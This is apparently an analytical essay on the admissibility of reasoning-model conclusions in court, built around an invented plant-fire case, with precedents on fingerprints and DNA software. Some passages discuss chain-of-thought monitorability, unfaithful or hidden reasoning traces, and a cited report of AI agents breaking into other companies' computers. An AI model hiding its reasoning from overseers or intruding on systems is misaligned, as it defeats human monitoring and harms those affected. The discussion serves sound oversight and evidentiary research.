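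Other proposals concern how a model works. Redwood Research wants developers to report opaque serial depth, which would help an expert judge whether a long chain of unwritten steps was possible. Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's is an informal disclosure of this kind, but it lacks the counting rules needed to check it. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) urges leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. An outsider could then estimate roughly how much unwritten reasoning to expect from a new model, though neither this relationship nor serial depth would show what the model did with the maintenance logs.

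One-off reports also go out of date. In *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026 after interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. Repeated reports could show an expert that a study of last year's model no longer applies. The legal case for disclosure has so far centred on misconduct. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

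Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to TNW, the code turns the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. A regulator can use that filing to question a developer about a model as a whole. The owner of a burnt-out chemical plant would first have to obtain the filing, which would describe the model in general and contain nothing about the pump.

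## Testing the conclusion instead of the reasoning

A court can also set the model's reasoning aside and ask whether its conclusion is right. An expert or a checking program can try to derive the conclusion from the evidence without relying on the model. Or someone can give the model cases whose answers they already know and count how often it gets them right. Neither approach requires the provider's withheld text or the model's internal activity.

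### A proof that does not depend on its trace

The clearest example of independent derivation comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic.

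The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

None of these checks used anything Claude wrote in its scratchpad. The proof would be just as correct if Claude's chain of thought had been unfaithful or lost. Its correctness also doesn't depend on whether a person can follow it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running four machine checks without an error. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, then a 265-page draft, relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

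A person still has to check that the formal statement says what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A version in Lean that forgets to exclude zero looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

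### Why few legal conclusions can be checked this way

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians agree on the axioms and because each permitted step leads only from true statements to true statements. The step from "slow to close" to "failed to close" can lead from a true statement to a false one, since a slow valve may still close. The maintenance logs may also contain mistakes, and nobody can prove that a list of possible causes is complete.

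An expert can still derive parts of the argument. Suppose the model says that about 35 kilograms of propane escaped from a 20-cubic-metre vessel of gas at 300 kelvin (27°C) as the pressure fell by 1 bar, or 100,000 pascals. The ideal gas law gives the lost mass as

m = M × V × Δp / (R × T) = 0.044 × 20 × 100,000 / (8.314 × 300) ≈ 35 kg

where M is the mass of a mole of propane in kilograms, V the volume, Δp the fall in pressure, R the gas constant and T the temperature. The figure is now as good as the engineer's measurements and the gas law, however the model arrived at it.

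But the calculation does not show where the propane escaped, because a leaking pump seal would have lowered the pressure in the same way. To find out, the engineer would have to take the valve and the pump apart, and the fire may have destroyed the evidence inside them.

Checking a formal proof takes much less work than finding one, but in the plant-fire case, checking the last step would require most of the investigation that the engineer hoped the model would replace. An engineer who completed that investigation could testify to its results without the model's answer. Otherwise, the engineer has to show that the model is usually right about such questions.

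### Tests on cases with known answers

Forensic scientists have had to test human judgement in the same way. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a clear print from a suspect and decides whether the same finger made both. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, treats this judgement as a "black box" inside the examiner's head. In a later addendum, PCAST repeated that the only way to validate such a method is to test how often examiners get the right answer.

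Bradford Ulery and colleagues, from the FBI Laboratory and outside groups, published the best-known test of this kind in 2011. They gave each of 169 examiners 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of the 744 pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and in the other 224 they came from different fingers. To make the test realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close but wrong matches. Among 3,628 definite decisions about prints from different fingers, the examiners wrongly declared a match in six, or 0.17 percent.

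PCAST recommended telling juries the upper end of the plausible range, 0.33 percent, or 1 in 306. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false matches in 995 decisions, or 4.2 percent, about 25 times the rate in the FBI study. The researchers thought 35 of these were probably clerical errors, but PCAST considers it improper to remove errors after seeing the results. An expert who quoted only one of these studies could badly mislead a jury about how often examiners are wrong.

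A single accuracy figure can also hide an imbalance between two kinds of error. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a later test on palm prints in which 226 examiners had a false-match rate of 0.7 percent but wrongly ruled out a true match 9.5 percent of the time. A court deciding whether to believe a declared match needs the false-match rate in particular.

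Besides sample size, PCAST's standard for these studies requires that the test cases resemble real ones and that nobody in contact with the examiners know the answers. The researchers must fix their design in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data. Separate groups should also reach similar results. The FBI study did not meet the independence requirement.

An expert's past cases cannot replace such a test. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of only one mistake among 11 million identifications. That rate is correct only if the bureau knew of every mistake. *Up to the Courts* recounts an exchange with a forensic witness who claimed an error rate of zero because every defendant they had testified against had been convicted. A model's provider would make the same error if it argued that the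 model's diagnoses of valve faults were accurate because no customer had complained about them.

### What 188 correct answers out of 200 can show

Suppose the engineer gives the model the logs from 200 past industrial incidents whose causes investigators have established. The model names the right cause in 188 and the wrong one in 12, an error rate of 6 percent.

Another 200 incidents would probably give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With p for the observed error rate and n for the number of cases, its two ends are

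(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Here that gives (0.0696 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192, or about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. If many testers each drew their own sample of incidents and calculated an interval in this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval does not mean that the conclusion about the valve has a 95 percent chance of being right.

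A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about the true error rate. PCAST calculates that after no errors in 100 tests, the rate could reasonably be as high as 3 percent, because a method with that rate would make no errors in 100 tests about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After no errors in ten tests, the rate could be as high as 26 percent.

The count should include only definite answers. PCAST imagines a method that gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 wrong ones. Dividing by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1 percent, even though every conclusion the method reached was wrong. If the model had answered "cannot tell" for another 100 incidents, the engineer would need to report those separately and not add them to the 188.

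Reliable answers to test against are harder to find for fires than for fingerprints. Researchers can collect prints from known fingers, but they can't burn down chemical plants to create test cases. They have to use past fires, where the recorded cause is an investigator's conclusion. If the investigator relied on the same kind of maintenance logs as the model, both could make the same mistake, and the test would count it as a correct answer. The engineer should therefore choose incidents in which physical evidence, such as an inspection of the broken part, established the cause.

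### How a court treated DNA software

The Sixth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, relied on known-answer tests in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police had found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The pistol carried DNA from three people. The program STRmix estimated that the person who contributed least had left only 7 percent of the DNA, which amounted to eight or nine cells. It calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not.

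The trial judge excluded this evidence, mainly because, according to Duke Law (2020), the Michigan police laboratory had not properly tested the software on samples this complex. The appeals court reversed, explaining that scientists can mix DNA from known people and check whether the program includes someone who did not contribute. In one study that used the DNA of 300,000 non-contributors, STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1 percent of the time, and most of its mistakes came with low ratios. This result bears on the error rate, one of the *Daubert* factors.

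The court also looked at whether the tests resembled the case. The smallest contributor to the DNA on the pistol supplied 7 percent of it, or 49 picograms. The laboratory had tested one mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4 percent and another in which the smallest contributor supplied 26 picograms. It had not reported false-positive rates for its tests on similar mixtures, but the court left such gaps to cross-examination.

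Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, criticises the ruling for not requiring separate error rates for mixtures of different complexity. The objection is fair because an average of 99.1 percent could include much worse results on the hardest samples. Even so, the evidence for STRmix was much better than anything the engineer is likely to have. The laboratory tested its own copy of the software, which answers the same narrow question every time, whereas a reasoning model gets a different question from each user.

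### From the test to the case

The engineer's 6 percent applies to the model that took the test. Afroze warns that a court can't assume a system in use performs like the version that researchers validated. If the provider updated the model between its answer about the fire and the test, the 188 correct answers came from a different model. The test should also use the original settings and wording. If the original prompt included a claim that the valve was at fault but the test question was neutral, the test did not measure how often the model is wrong when a client suggests the answer.

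The past incidents may also be easier to explain than the disputed fire. Investigators are more likely to establish a cause when the evidence is clear, so a set of solved cases tends to leave out the hardest ones. Suppose the engineer divides the 200 incidents by whether the logs recorded the state of the failed part.

| Did the logs record the part's state? | Incidents | Wrong answers | Error rate | 95 percent interval |
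|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 4 | 2.5% | 1.0–6.3% |
| No | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10.5–34.8% |
| All incidents | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |

No log entry gives the valve's position when the fire began, so this case belongs with the 40. The relevant error rate is 20 percent, and its interval is wide because the group is small. The engineer should choose such groups before seeing the results, since dividing the cases in enough ways will eventually produce a group with a low error rate.

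A model may also have seen the answers in training, since reports on major industrial accidents are often public. It might then recall the cause of a fire without inferring anything from the logs, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it could diagnose a fire that no report describes. Changing the plant's name and the dates may not prevent this, because an unusual sequence of events can identify an accident. Unpublished files from insurers, or investigations that ended after the developer collected its training data, would make a better test.

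Finally, the engineer may have chosen the answer from several runs. Suppose the client wants the valve blamed, but the model blames it in only 20 percent of runs. If the engineer runs the model ten times, the chance that at least one run blames the valve is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the engineer keeps that run and discards the rest, the error rate of a single run no longer applies. The defence should therefore ask for every run. An engineer can use the majority answer from ten runs, but must test that same method on the past incidents.

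### When repeated runs agree

If the model blamed the valve in 96 of 100 runs, the agreement would show that the answer was not a fluke of one run. The engineer might present it as confirmation, but Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, distinguish how accurate a system is from how consistent it is, and a model can be consistently wrong. If the clock on the pressure recorder was an hour slow, the model would use the same wrong times in every run.

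The US Department of Justice suggested to PCAST that the chance of two fingerprint examiners making the same error is the product of their error rates. By that reasoning, two runs of a model with a 6 percent error rate would both be wrong only 0.36 percent of the time. PCAST rejected the department's calculation because it is valid only if the errors are unrelated, and a difficult print may mislead both examiners.

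Repeating a run reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Imagine two models that are each wrong 6 percent of the time. One errs at random, so each run on any incident has a 6 percent chance of being wrong. If the engineer runs it five times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.2 percent. The other model always gives the same wrong answer on the same 6 percent of incidents and is right on the rest. Its five runs always agree, so the majority answer is still wrong 6 percent of the time.

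The engineer can find out which of these the model resembles by running each of the 200 known cases several times. If the model mostly repeats its 12 wrong answers, more runs will not make the conclusion about the fire much more reliable. People repeat some errors too. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. PCAST notes that they also repeated about 30 percent of their false exclusions.

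A second model from another company is a somewhat better check, though it may have learned from much of the same text and would read the same logs. People who check Lean proofs take more care to keep their checks independent. They run a proof through several separately written checkers in the hope that no two share a bug (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Running one model 100 times offers no comparable protection. After AI models helped find several bugs in these checkers in 2026, Breitner wrote a new one, along with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false result.

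### Is tested accuracy enough?

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023) that criminal courts should prefer systems whose workings people can follow. They argue that these systems can do as well as opaque ones or better, partly because people can find and correct their mistakes, and they reject the common assumption that opaque systems are more accurate. They conclude that the government should have to justify using an opaque system against a defendant.

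In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit took the opposite approach with TrueAllele, another DNA program. Hunter Anderson's lawyers wanted its source code, the full text of the program. The court held that they did not need it, because they already had the algorithm and could run the software themselves on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The developer had also compared TrueAllele's result with those of five unrelated programs, which gave similar answers. A 2014 study had put TrueAllele's false-positive rate at 0.005 percent.

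The government's expert had helped conduct that study and co-written seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies in evidence. The court left his or her involvement to cross-examination because anonymous scientists had reviewed the work. Other judges have wanted more access. Afroze cites a 2021 decision in which a New Jersey court ordered TrueAllele's developer to show the defence its source code under a protective order.

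Garrett and Rudin have the stronger argument when an interpretable system can do the same job. A points system, for example, might add three points for a postponed repair and two for a slow closing test, and anyone can redo the sum that produced the score. A chain of thought may not be what produced a reasoning model's answer, so making it visible does not turn the model into the kind of system they recommend. But with a points system, someone still has to read the logs and decide which points apply, which is much of what the engineer wanted the model to do.

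Tested accuracy can justify relying on an opaque system when the tests closely match the case and the other side can run its own tests. TrueAllele came much closer to meeting these conditions than the model in the plant-fire case. If the provider withdraws the model, the defence can't test it. Even a well-run test gives only an error rate, which can't show whether the conclusion about the valve is one of the errors. This is one reason to read the trace as well.

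### People also misreport their reasons

Supporters of tested accuracy can point out that courts already rely on experts who may not know how they reached their opinions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people can be unaware of how they reached a judgment. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

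Forensic experts can also let a conclusion influence how they read the evidence. PCAST describes FBI research on fingerprint examiners. In more than 90 percent of their identifications, the examiners changed the features they had marked on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's print, and they added features more often than they removed them. The finished markings look like the reasons for the match, but the examiner may have added some of them because the prints already seemed to match.

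This is a good reason to test human experts too, but it doesn't justify treating a model as just another expert. The shoppers explained their choice after making it, just as Claude described carrying the 1 after it had added 36 and 59. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it, so the stocking experiment is weak evidence about how faithful such a trace is. Nisbett and Wilson also studied quick, everyday judgements, whereas an engineer who spends a week on calculations leaves notes, measurements and photographs that others can check.

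PCAST observes that fingerprint examiners tend to make different mistakes, so a second examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion may well catch an error. But if thousands of engineers consult the same model, it may mislead all of them in the same way. Unlike a model, an expert also testifies under oath and can lose a career over a careless opinion.

A model is easier to retest than a person because it doesn't remember its last answer when run in a fresh session with no access to earlier conversations. The engineer can therefore repeat the test within minutes. Ulery and colleagues waited about seven months before showing examiners the same prints again, and some may still have remembered them.

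## Combining the evidence on a single inference

A court may have an error rate covering many of a model's conclusions, a trace for a single conclusion, and a provider's figure for hidden reasoning. It must still decide how to assess the claim about the valve. No court or study has prescribed a way to combine these kinds of evidence, so the procedure below is a proposal. Under it, the parties settle whatever they can directly before they argue about the model's reasoning.

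### Narrowing the dispute

The engineer should start by writing down exactly what the model concluded, which here is that a shut-off valve failed to close fully and that the vapour that burned escaped through it. "The valve caused the fire" is too loose, because it could refer to a leak, a leak large enough to feed a fire, or the firm's neglect. Reaching the exact conclusion requires at least four steps.

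| Step | Support that does not depend on the model |
|---|---|
| The valve was slow to close | The log entry |
| It failed to close fully on the night | None in the logs, though an inspection might provide some |
| The pressure fell before the fire began | The pressure record, if its clock was right |
| The vapour escaped through the valve and not the pump | None in the logs, though an inspection might provide some |

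The next check is whether the conclusion follows from the visible text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports on 697 traces in which models miscounted items. In 434 of them (62 percent), a reader could not derive the model's number from the written reasoning. The plant-fire trace has the same fault, since nothing in it connects "slow to close" with "failed to close". The defence can point this out without knowing anything about the hidden part.

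The parties should then ask the provider what its 35 percent figure covers, because they can request text that was withheld but need tests to investigate computation that was never written down. Whatever the answer, the engineer should also rerun the question in neutral wording.

It also matters which version of the reasoning the engineer has read. Li and colleagues distinguish a model's internal activity, its raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user. An engineer who has read only a summary can't rule out that the model doubted its conclusion. If the raw trace is available, Young recommends treating any difference between the trace and the answer as a sign that the answer may have left out some reasoning.

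Next, the engineer should establish as many steps as possible without relying on the model. If the valve survived the fire and an inspection finds debris holding it open, the model's reasons for that step no longer matter. The engineer can check the pressure recorder's clock against the time stamps of the plant's alarms. Any step that can't be established this way rests on the model, and the engineer needs the model's results on cases with known answers to support it. In the invented test of 200 incidents, the model was wrong 6 percent of the time overall, and 20 percent of the time when the logs did not record the state of the failed part.

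### When a reader finds nothing wrong

Suppose an expert then reads the visible trace and finds no mistake. How reassuring that is depends on three rates:

- e, the error rate for conclusions of this kind before anyone reads the trace
- s, the detection rate, or the share of wrong conclusions that the reader flags as suspect
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct conclusions that the reader flags

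The chance that a conclusion is wrong after the reader has found nothing wrong is

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all conclusions that are wrong but that the reader accepts, and the denominator is the share that the reader accepts, right or wrong.

In an invented example, e = 6 percent, s = 60 percent and f = 10 percent. Of 1,000 conclusions, 60 are wrong and 940 are correct. The reader flags 36 of the wrong ones and 94 of the correct ones. Of the 870 unflagged conclusions, 24 are wrong, so the chance of error for an unflagged conclusion is 2.8 percent, down from 6 percent before the check. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10 percent and varies the other two.

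| Detection rate | Chance of error if e is 6% | Chance of error if e is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 18% |
| 10% | 6% | 20% |

The right-hand column uses the error rate for incidents like this fire.

With a detection rate of 10 percent, the reader flags wrong and correct conclusions equally often, so a clean reading doesn't change the chance of error. If the detection rate were only 5 percent, a clean reading would raise the chance of error from 6 to 6.3 percent. The rate could be that low if the model's arguments were smoother when it was wrong.

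A flag doesn't prove an error either. In the example, only 36 of the 130 conclusions the reader flags (28 percent) are wrong, so the engineer should treat a flag as a reason to investigate the step.

Researchers have measured similar rates for AI readers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models write 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, then had eight models read the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The best reader, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73 percent of the solutions that contained an error and 4 percent of those that did not. On average, the eight readers flagged 62 percent of the flawed solutions and about 35 percent of the sound ones. Qwen3-32B flagged 68 percent of the flawed solutions but also 62 percent of the sound ones, so when it found nothing wrong, that was little evidence that the solution was sound.

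These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because they include solutions with any false step, even the 24 that still reached the right answer. Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of the solutions with wrong answers. A physics derivation probably also gives a reader more to check than an argument from maintenance logs does.

### Where the 35 percent comes in

The share of reasoning that is hidden can affect the result only by changing one of the three rates, because the formula has no separate term for it.

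The error rate from known-answer tests already includes the effect of the reasoning the model usually leaves unwritten, because it also left reasoning unwritten during the tests. If an unusually large share of the reasoning is hidden in the run being assessed, the engineer could group the tested incidents by the share hidden in each. Suppose the model was wrong in 5 of 40 runs with more than 30 percent hidden and in 7 of 160 runs with less hidden. The engineer would then have some reason to start from an error rate of 12.5 percent instead of the overall 6 percent, although with so few errors the difference might be due to chance.

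The detection rate depends more directly on which parts of the trace are hidden than on how much is hidden. For example, one provider might withhold 35 percent of each trace, all of it repeated log entries, and readers might still catch 60 percent of wrong conclusions. Another might withhold only 2 percent, but if that part contains the sentences in which the model guesses at missing facts, readers might catch only 10 percent. Suppose that, for both providers, 6 percent of conclusions are wrong and readers mistakenly flag 10 percent of correct ones. When readers find no problem, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is then 2.8 percent for the first provider and 6 percent for the second. The court therefore can't infer anything about whether the valve was at fault from the 35 percent figure alone.

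Hiding part of a model's reasoning can also increase false alarms. If the provider withholds the passage where the model corrects a mistake, the reader will see only the mistake. Even in a complete trace, a mistake does not always mean the conclusion is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of models doing school mathematics, found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

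### What evidence about the trace would be enough

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test whether the traces represent how the model reached its decisions. An engineer who testifies that the reasoning contains no mistake should have to meet a similar standard. The following would be sufficient:

- The tests use the same model version and settings as the run in evidence, and readers see the same kind of trace. If the court has only a summary, the readers should get only summaries.
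- The tasks are similar. Here that means finding the cause of an accident from maintenance logs, including logs that do not record the state of the failed part.
- The traces contain errors of the relevant kind, such as treating a slow valve as an open one, overlooking a rival cause or trusting a wrong clock.
- The results give detection and false-alarm rates, with intervals, for the kind of reader who will testify.
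- Someone has tested whether the conclusion depends on the key steps.
- The opposing party can examine the test cases and results, and can run the model itself.

Lawyers will probably argue most about whether a system's tests were similar enough to the case. Under the note to the 2025 draft of Rule 707, which is not in force, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", as reprinted in *Proposed Rule 707*. According to RumbergerKirk's *New AI Rule, Old Standard*, the note's example was a DNA mixture from several people who were probably related. Tests on mixtures from strangers would not be enough to validate a system for such a case, and tests on well-documented accidents would not be enough for the plant fire.

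Planted errors are convenient because the tester knows where they are, but Yeadon and colleagues warn that such errors may not resemble the ones models actually make. Failures also aren't always confined to one sentence. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) found that on some logic problems the models had chosen the wrong procedure. The engineer should therefore test readers on the model's real mistakes as well.

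However, real mistakes may be scarce. The invented test of 200 incidents produced only 12. If a reader catches 7 of them, the detection rate is 58 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 32 to 81 percent. With an error rate of 6 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the chance of error after a clean reading could then be from 1.3 to 4.6 percent. Catching 60 of 100 mistakes would narrow the interval for the detection rate to between 50 and 69 percent.

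The readers must not know the answers. In another part of their experiment, Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the AI readers that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the readers flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they saw no answer, and Fable 5's rate fell from 83 to 19 percent. When a reader had previously found the exact false step, it now passed the solution more than half the time. An engineer who already believes the valve was at fault may be in a similar position, so somebody who does not know the client's theory should read the trace.

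The official answers also need checking. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the published exam they used and judged 16 of the answers to be wrong or physically defective.

Tests of whether the answer depended on the written steps should use the original prompt. Du and colleagues found that 58 percent of a small model's reasoning traces contained at least one step that clearly shifted the probability of its final answer. When they added a cue suggesting an answer, the share fell to 15 percent. If the engineer's question hinted at the valve, a test with neutral wording could make the written steps look more influential than they were. The court should also ask how the expert measured dependence. Jia and colleagues compared a model that usually acknowledged hints with one that did so much less often, and one of their measures of whether the answer needed the trace ranked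 the two models in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues propose a short form for reporting such results, which they call a licensing statement. It states the claim, lists the material the researchers examined, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. The engineer's version might look like this, with invented results.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's internal processing to the trace | No test | Assumed |
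| From the trace to the conclusion | Changing the valve's closing time in the trace cut the valve answers from 90 to 30 in 100 runs | Supported |
| From the trace to the reader's verdict | The reader flagged 60 of 100 wrong conclusions and 20 of 200 correct ones | Supported |

Under this scheme, evidence justifies a claim only if it supports every link the claim needs. The engineer could say that a clean reading makes an error less likely, because the formula works whether or not the trace is faithful. To say that the model blamed the valve for the reasons it wrote down, the engineer would also need evidence that the trace reflects the model's internal processing. Nobody has tested this, so the second claim is justified only if the trace does reflect that processing.

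### Questions for cross-examination

An expert who kept good records could answer most of these questions in a sentence or two:

- What exactly did you type, which files did you attach, and did either mention anyone's theory of the fire?
- How many times did you run the question, and what did the other runs conclude?
- Which model version and settings did you use, and can we run them today?
- What does the 35 percent count?
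- Did you read the raw reasoning or a summary?
- Which log entry shows that the valve failed to close, as opposed to closing slowly?
- Why did you rule out the pump, and could you defend that reason if you had never seen the model's answer?
- On how many past incidents did you test the model, and how often was it wrong when the logs did not record the failed part's state?
- When you read traces without knowing the answers, how many wrong conclusions did you catch, and how many correct ones did you reject?
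- What happened to the conclusion when you changed the entry about the slow valve?

Harris (2026), in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, also asks judges to consider how much a model's answers may vary between runs before they stop being reliable. An expert who cannot explain a tool runs a serious risk of having the testimony excluded. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, describe *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which an expert on patent damages used software that scored each patent's importance but could not explain how it calculated the scores. The federal court in Delaware excluded the testimony. It was especially concerned because the software had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents.

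If a defence expert objects that a third of the reasoning is missing, the owner's lawyer can also ask which step is wrong or unsupported, and the expert should have to answer.

### Should hidden reasoning rule out the conclusion?

Call a piece of reasoning material if a mistake in it could change the conclusion. The defence could then argue as follows:

1. A party must be able to contest the reasons for a conclusion that a court uses against it.
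2. Nobody can contest a reason they cannot see.
3. Some of the material reasons for the model's conclusion are hidden.
4. The court should therefore exclude the conclusion.

This argument is appealing because it is fair. Suppose that, in withheld text, the model ruled out the pump because it misread the pump's temperature limit as 90 degrees instead of 70. The defence could quickly correct that error if it saw the text. The model being right about most other fires does little to help the maintenance firm. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that people need to know the rationale for a decision in order to challenge it.

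One objection is that the argument would exclude too much. Every model does material computation inside its forward passes, so no model's conclusion could be used in court, however easily someone could check it. The defence might accept this and reply that human experts, who also have hidden reasons, at least testify under oath. But the rule would then exclude even a conversion from bar to psi that anyone can redo on a calculator.

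The owner can also argue that a party can contest a conclusion without seeing the reason for it. The defence could take the valve apart, present its own evidence about the pump, or change an entry in the logs and run the model again. This is a good reply when those options exist, but it fails if the fire destroyed both parts and the provider has withdrawn the model, because the defence then has neither the reason nor any other way to test the result.

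The argument therefore supports a narrower rule, under which a court excludes a conclusion if a material reason is hidden and the other side has no practical way to test the conclusion itself. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) takes a similar position, holding that a court cannot meaningfully assess an algorithm without knowing its design, data and validation procedure. This requires enough information to test the system, but not every step of its reasoning.

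A criminal court might have to be stricter. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and Harris calls it an open question whether anyone can confront a machine's opinion. The plant fire is a civil case, so that right does not apply.

### Does tested accuracy make hidden reasoning irrelevant?

The owner could make the opposite argument:

1. The court needs to know how likely the conclusion is to be right.
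2. Tests on known-answer cases establish this.
3. Once they have, nothing about the model's reasoning can change the answer.
4. Hidden reasoning is therefore irrelevant.

Many people who work with forensic tools would accept at least part of this. In interviews for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, the manager of an American crime laboratory said, "I can test the black box and show it's fit for purpose." Another manager disagreed, because a validation test is limited by what the testers feed into it.

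Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, give the most careful defence of relying on systems that nobody can fully explain. They compare this reliance to trusting a weather forecast, which people can reasonably do without understanding how meteorologists calculate it. They argue that a court can justifiably believe a system's output if the court has good reason to think the system is reliable.

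However, Durán and colleagues do not think accuracy alone is enough. Their counterexample is a 2016 study whose software sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. No scientific theory connects facial features with crime, so they see no reason to believe the software's classification of a new face. Besides test results, they want scientific grounds for thinking that the input contains the relevant information, and signs that trained practitioners accept the method and use it properly.

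The same worry applies to the plant fire, because no log entry records the valve's position. If valves caused 80 percent of the past incidents whose logs also omitted the valve's position, a program that always answered "valve" would be right 80 percent of the time without reading the logs. The model's 20 percent error rate on those incidents would then be no evidence of skill. The engineer should report how accurate always answering "valve" would have been.

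In the first example, a clean reading of the trace cut the chance of error from 6 to 2.8 percent, so the claim that nothing about the reasoning can change the answer is also wrong. The owner can correctly reply that only known-answer tests show how much such a reading is worth, but would then be conceding that the trace matters, and therefore that what the provider leaves out matters too.

Some questions have no comparable cases. Suppose the plant used a unique process with a valve built specially for it. Nobody then knows the error rate or the detection rate, so the formula can't be used. The owner could use results for industrial valves in general, but part of the dispute is whether this valve behaves like the others.

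The engineer could instead break the argument into steps that can be tested. For example, a workshop could build a copy of the valve and record how often a slow closure leaves it partly open. But if an argument has three steps, each with an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The tests also cannot show that the engineer chose the right steps. Any untested step needs a reason that an expert can defend without the model, and if there is none, the court has a strong case for exclusion.

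### What different findings would support

Rule 702 sets no maximum error rate for expert evidence, so weighing these findings requires judgement. The table shows what each finding would support in the plant-fire case if nothing else affected the assessment.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The engineer cannot produce the prompt or identify the model version | Exclusion |
| The model stops blaming the valve when the prompt no longer mentions the client's theory | Exclusion, unless other evidence points to the valve |
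| No comparable cases exist, no independent evidence supports the key step, and the defence cannot run the model | Exclusion |
| The model does clearly better than a simple guess on similar incidents but is wrong 20 percent of the time, and readers catch few of its errors | Reduced weight, with the 20 percent disclosed |
| The model's error rate on similar incidents is low, readers catch most of its errors, and the defence has run its own tests | Acceptance, with the error rates disclosed |
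| An inspection shows that the valve was stuck open before the fire | Acceptance of that step, whatever the model hid |
| The provider reports that 35 percent of the reasoning was hidden and explains nothing | No change in either direction |

A judge can admit part of an expert's opinion and exclude the rest. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), an expert for Anthropic used Claude to format citations, and one of the citations it produced was false. According to Dyer and colleagues, the judge struck only the paragraph that contained the false citation, but noted that the mistake damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. The judge in the plant-fire case could similarly admit the engineer's calculation of how much vapour escaped, which anyone can repeat, and exclude the opinion that it escaped through the valve.
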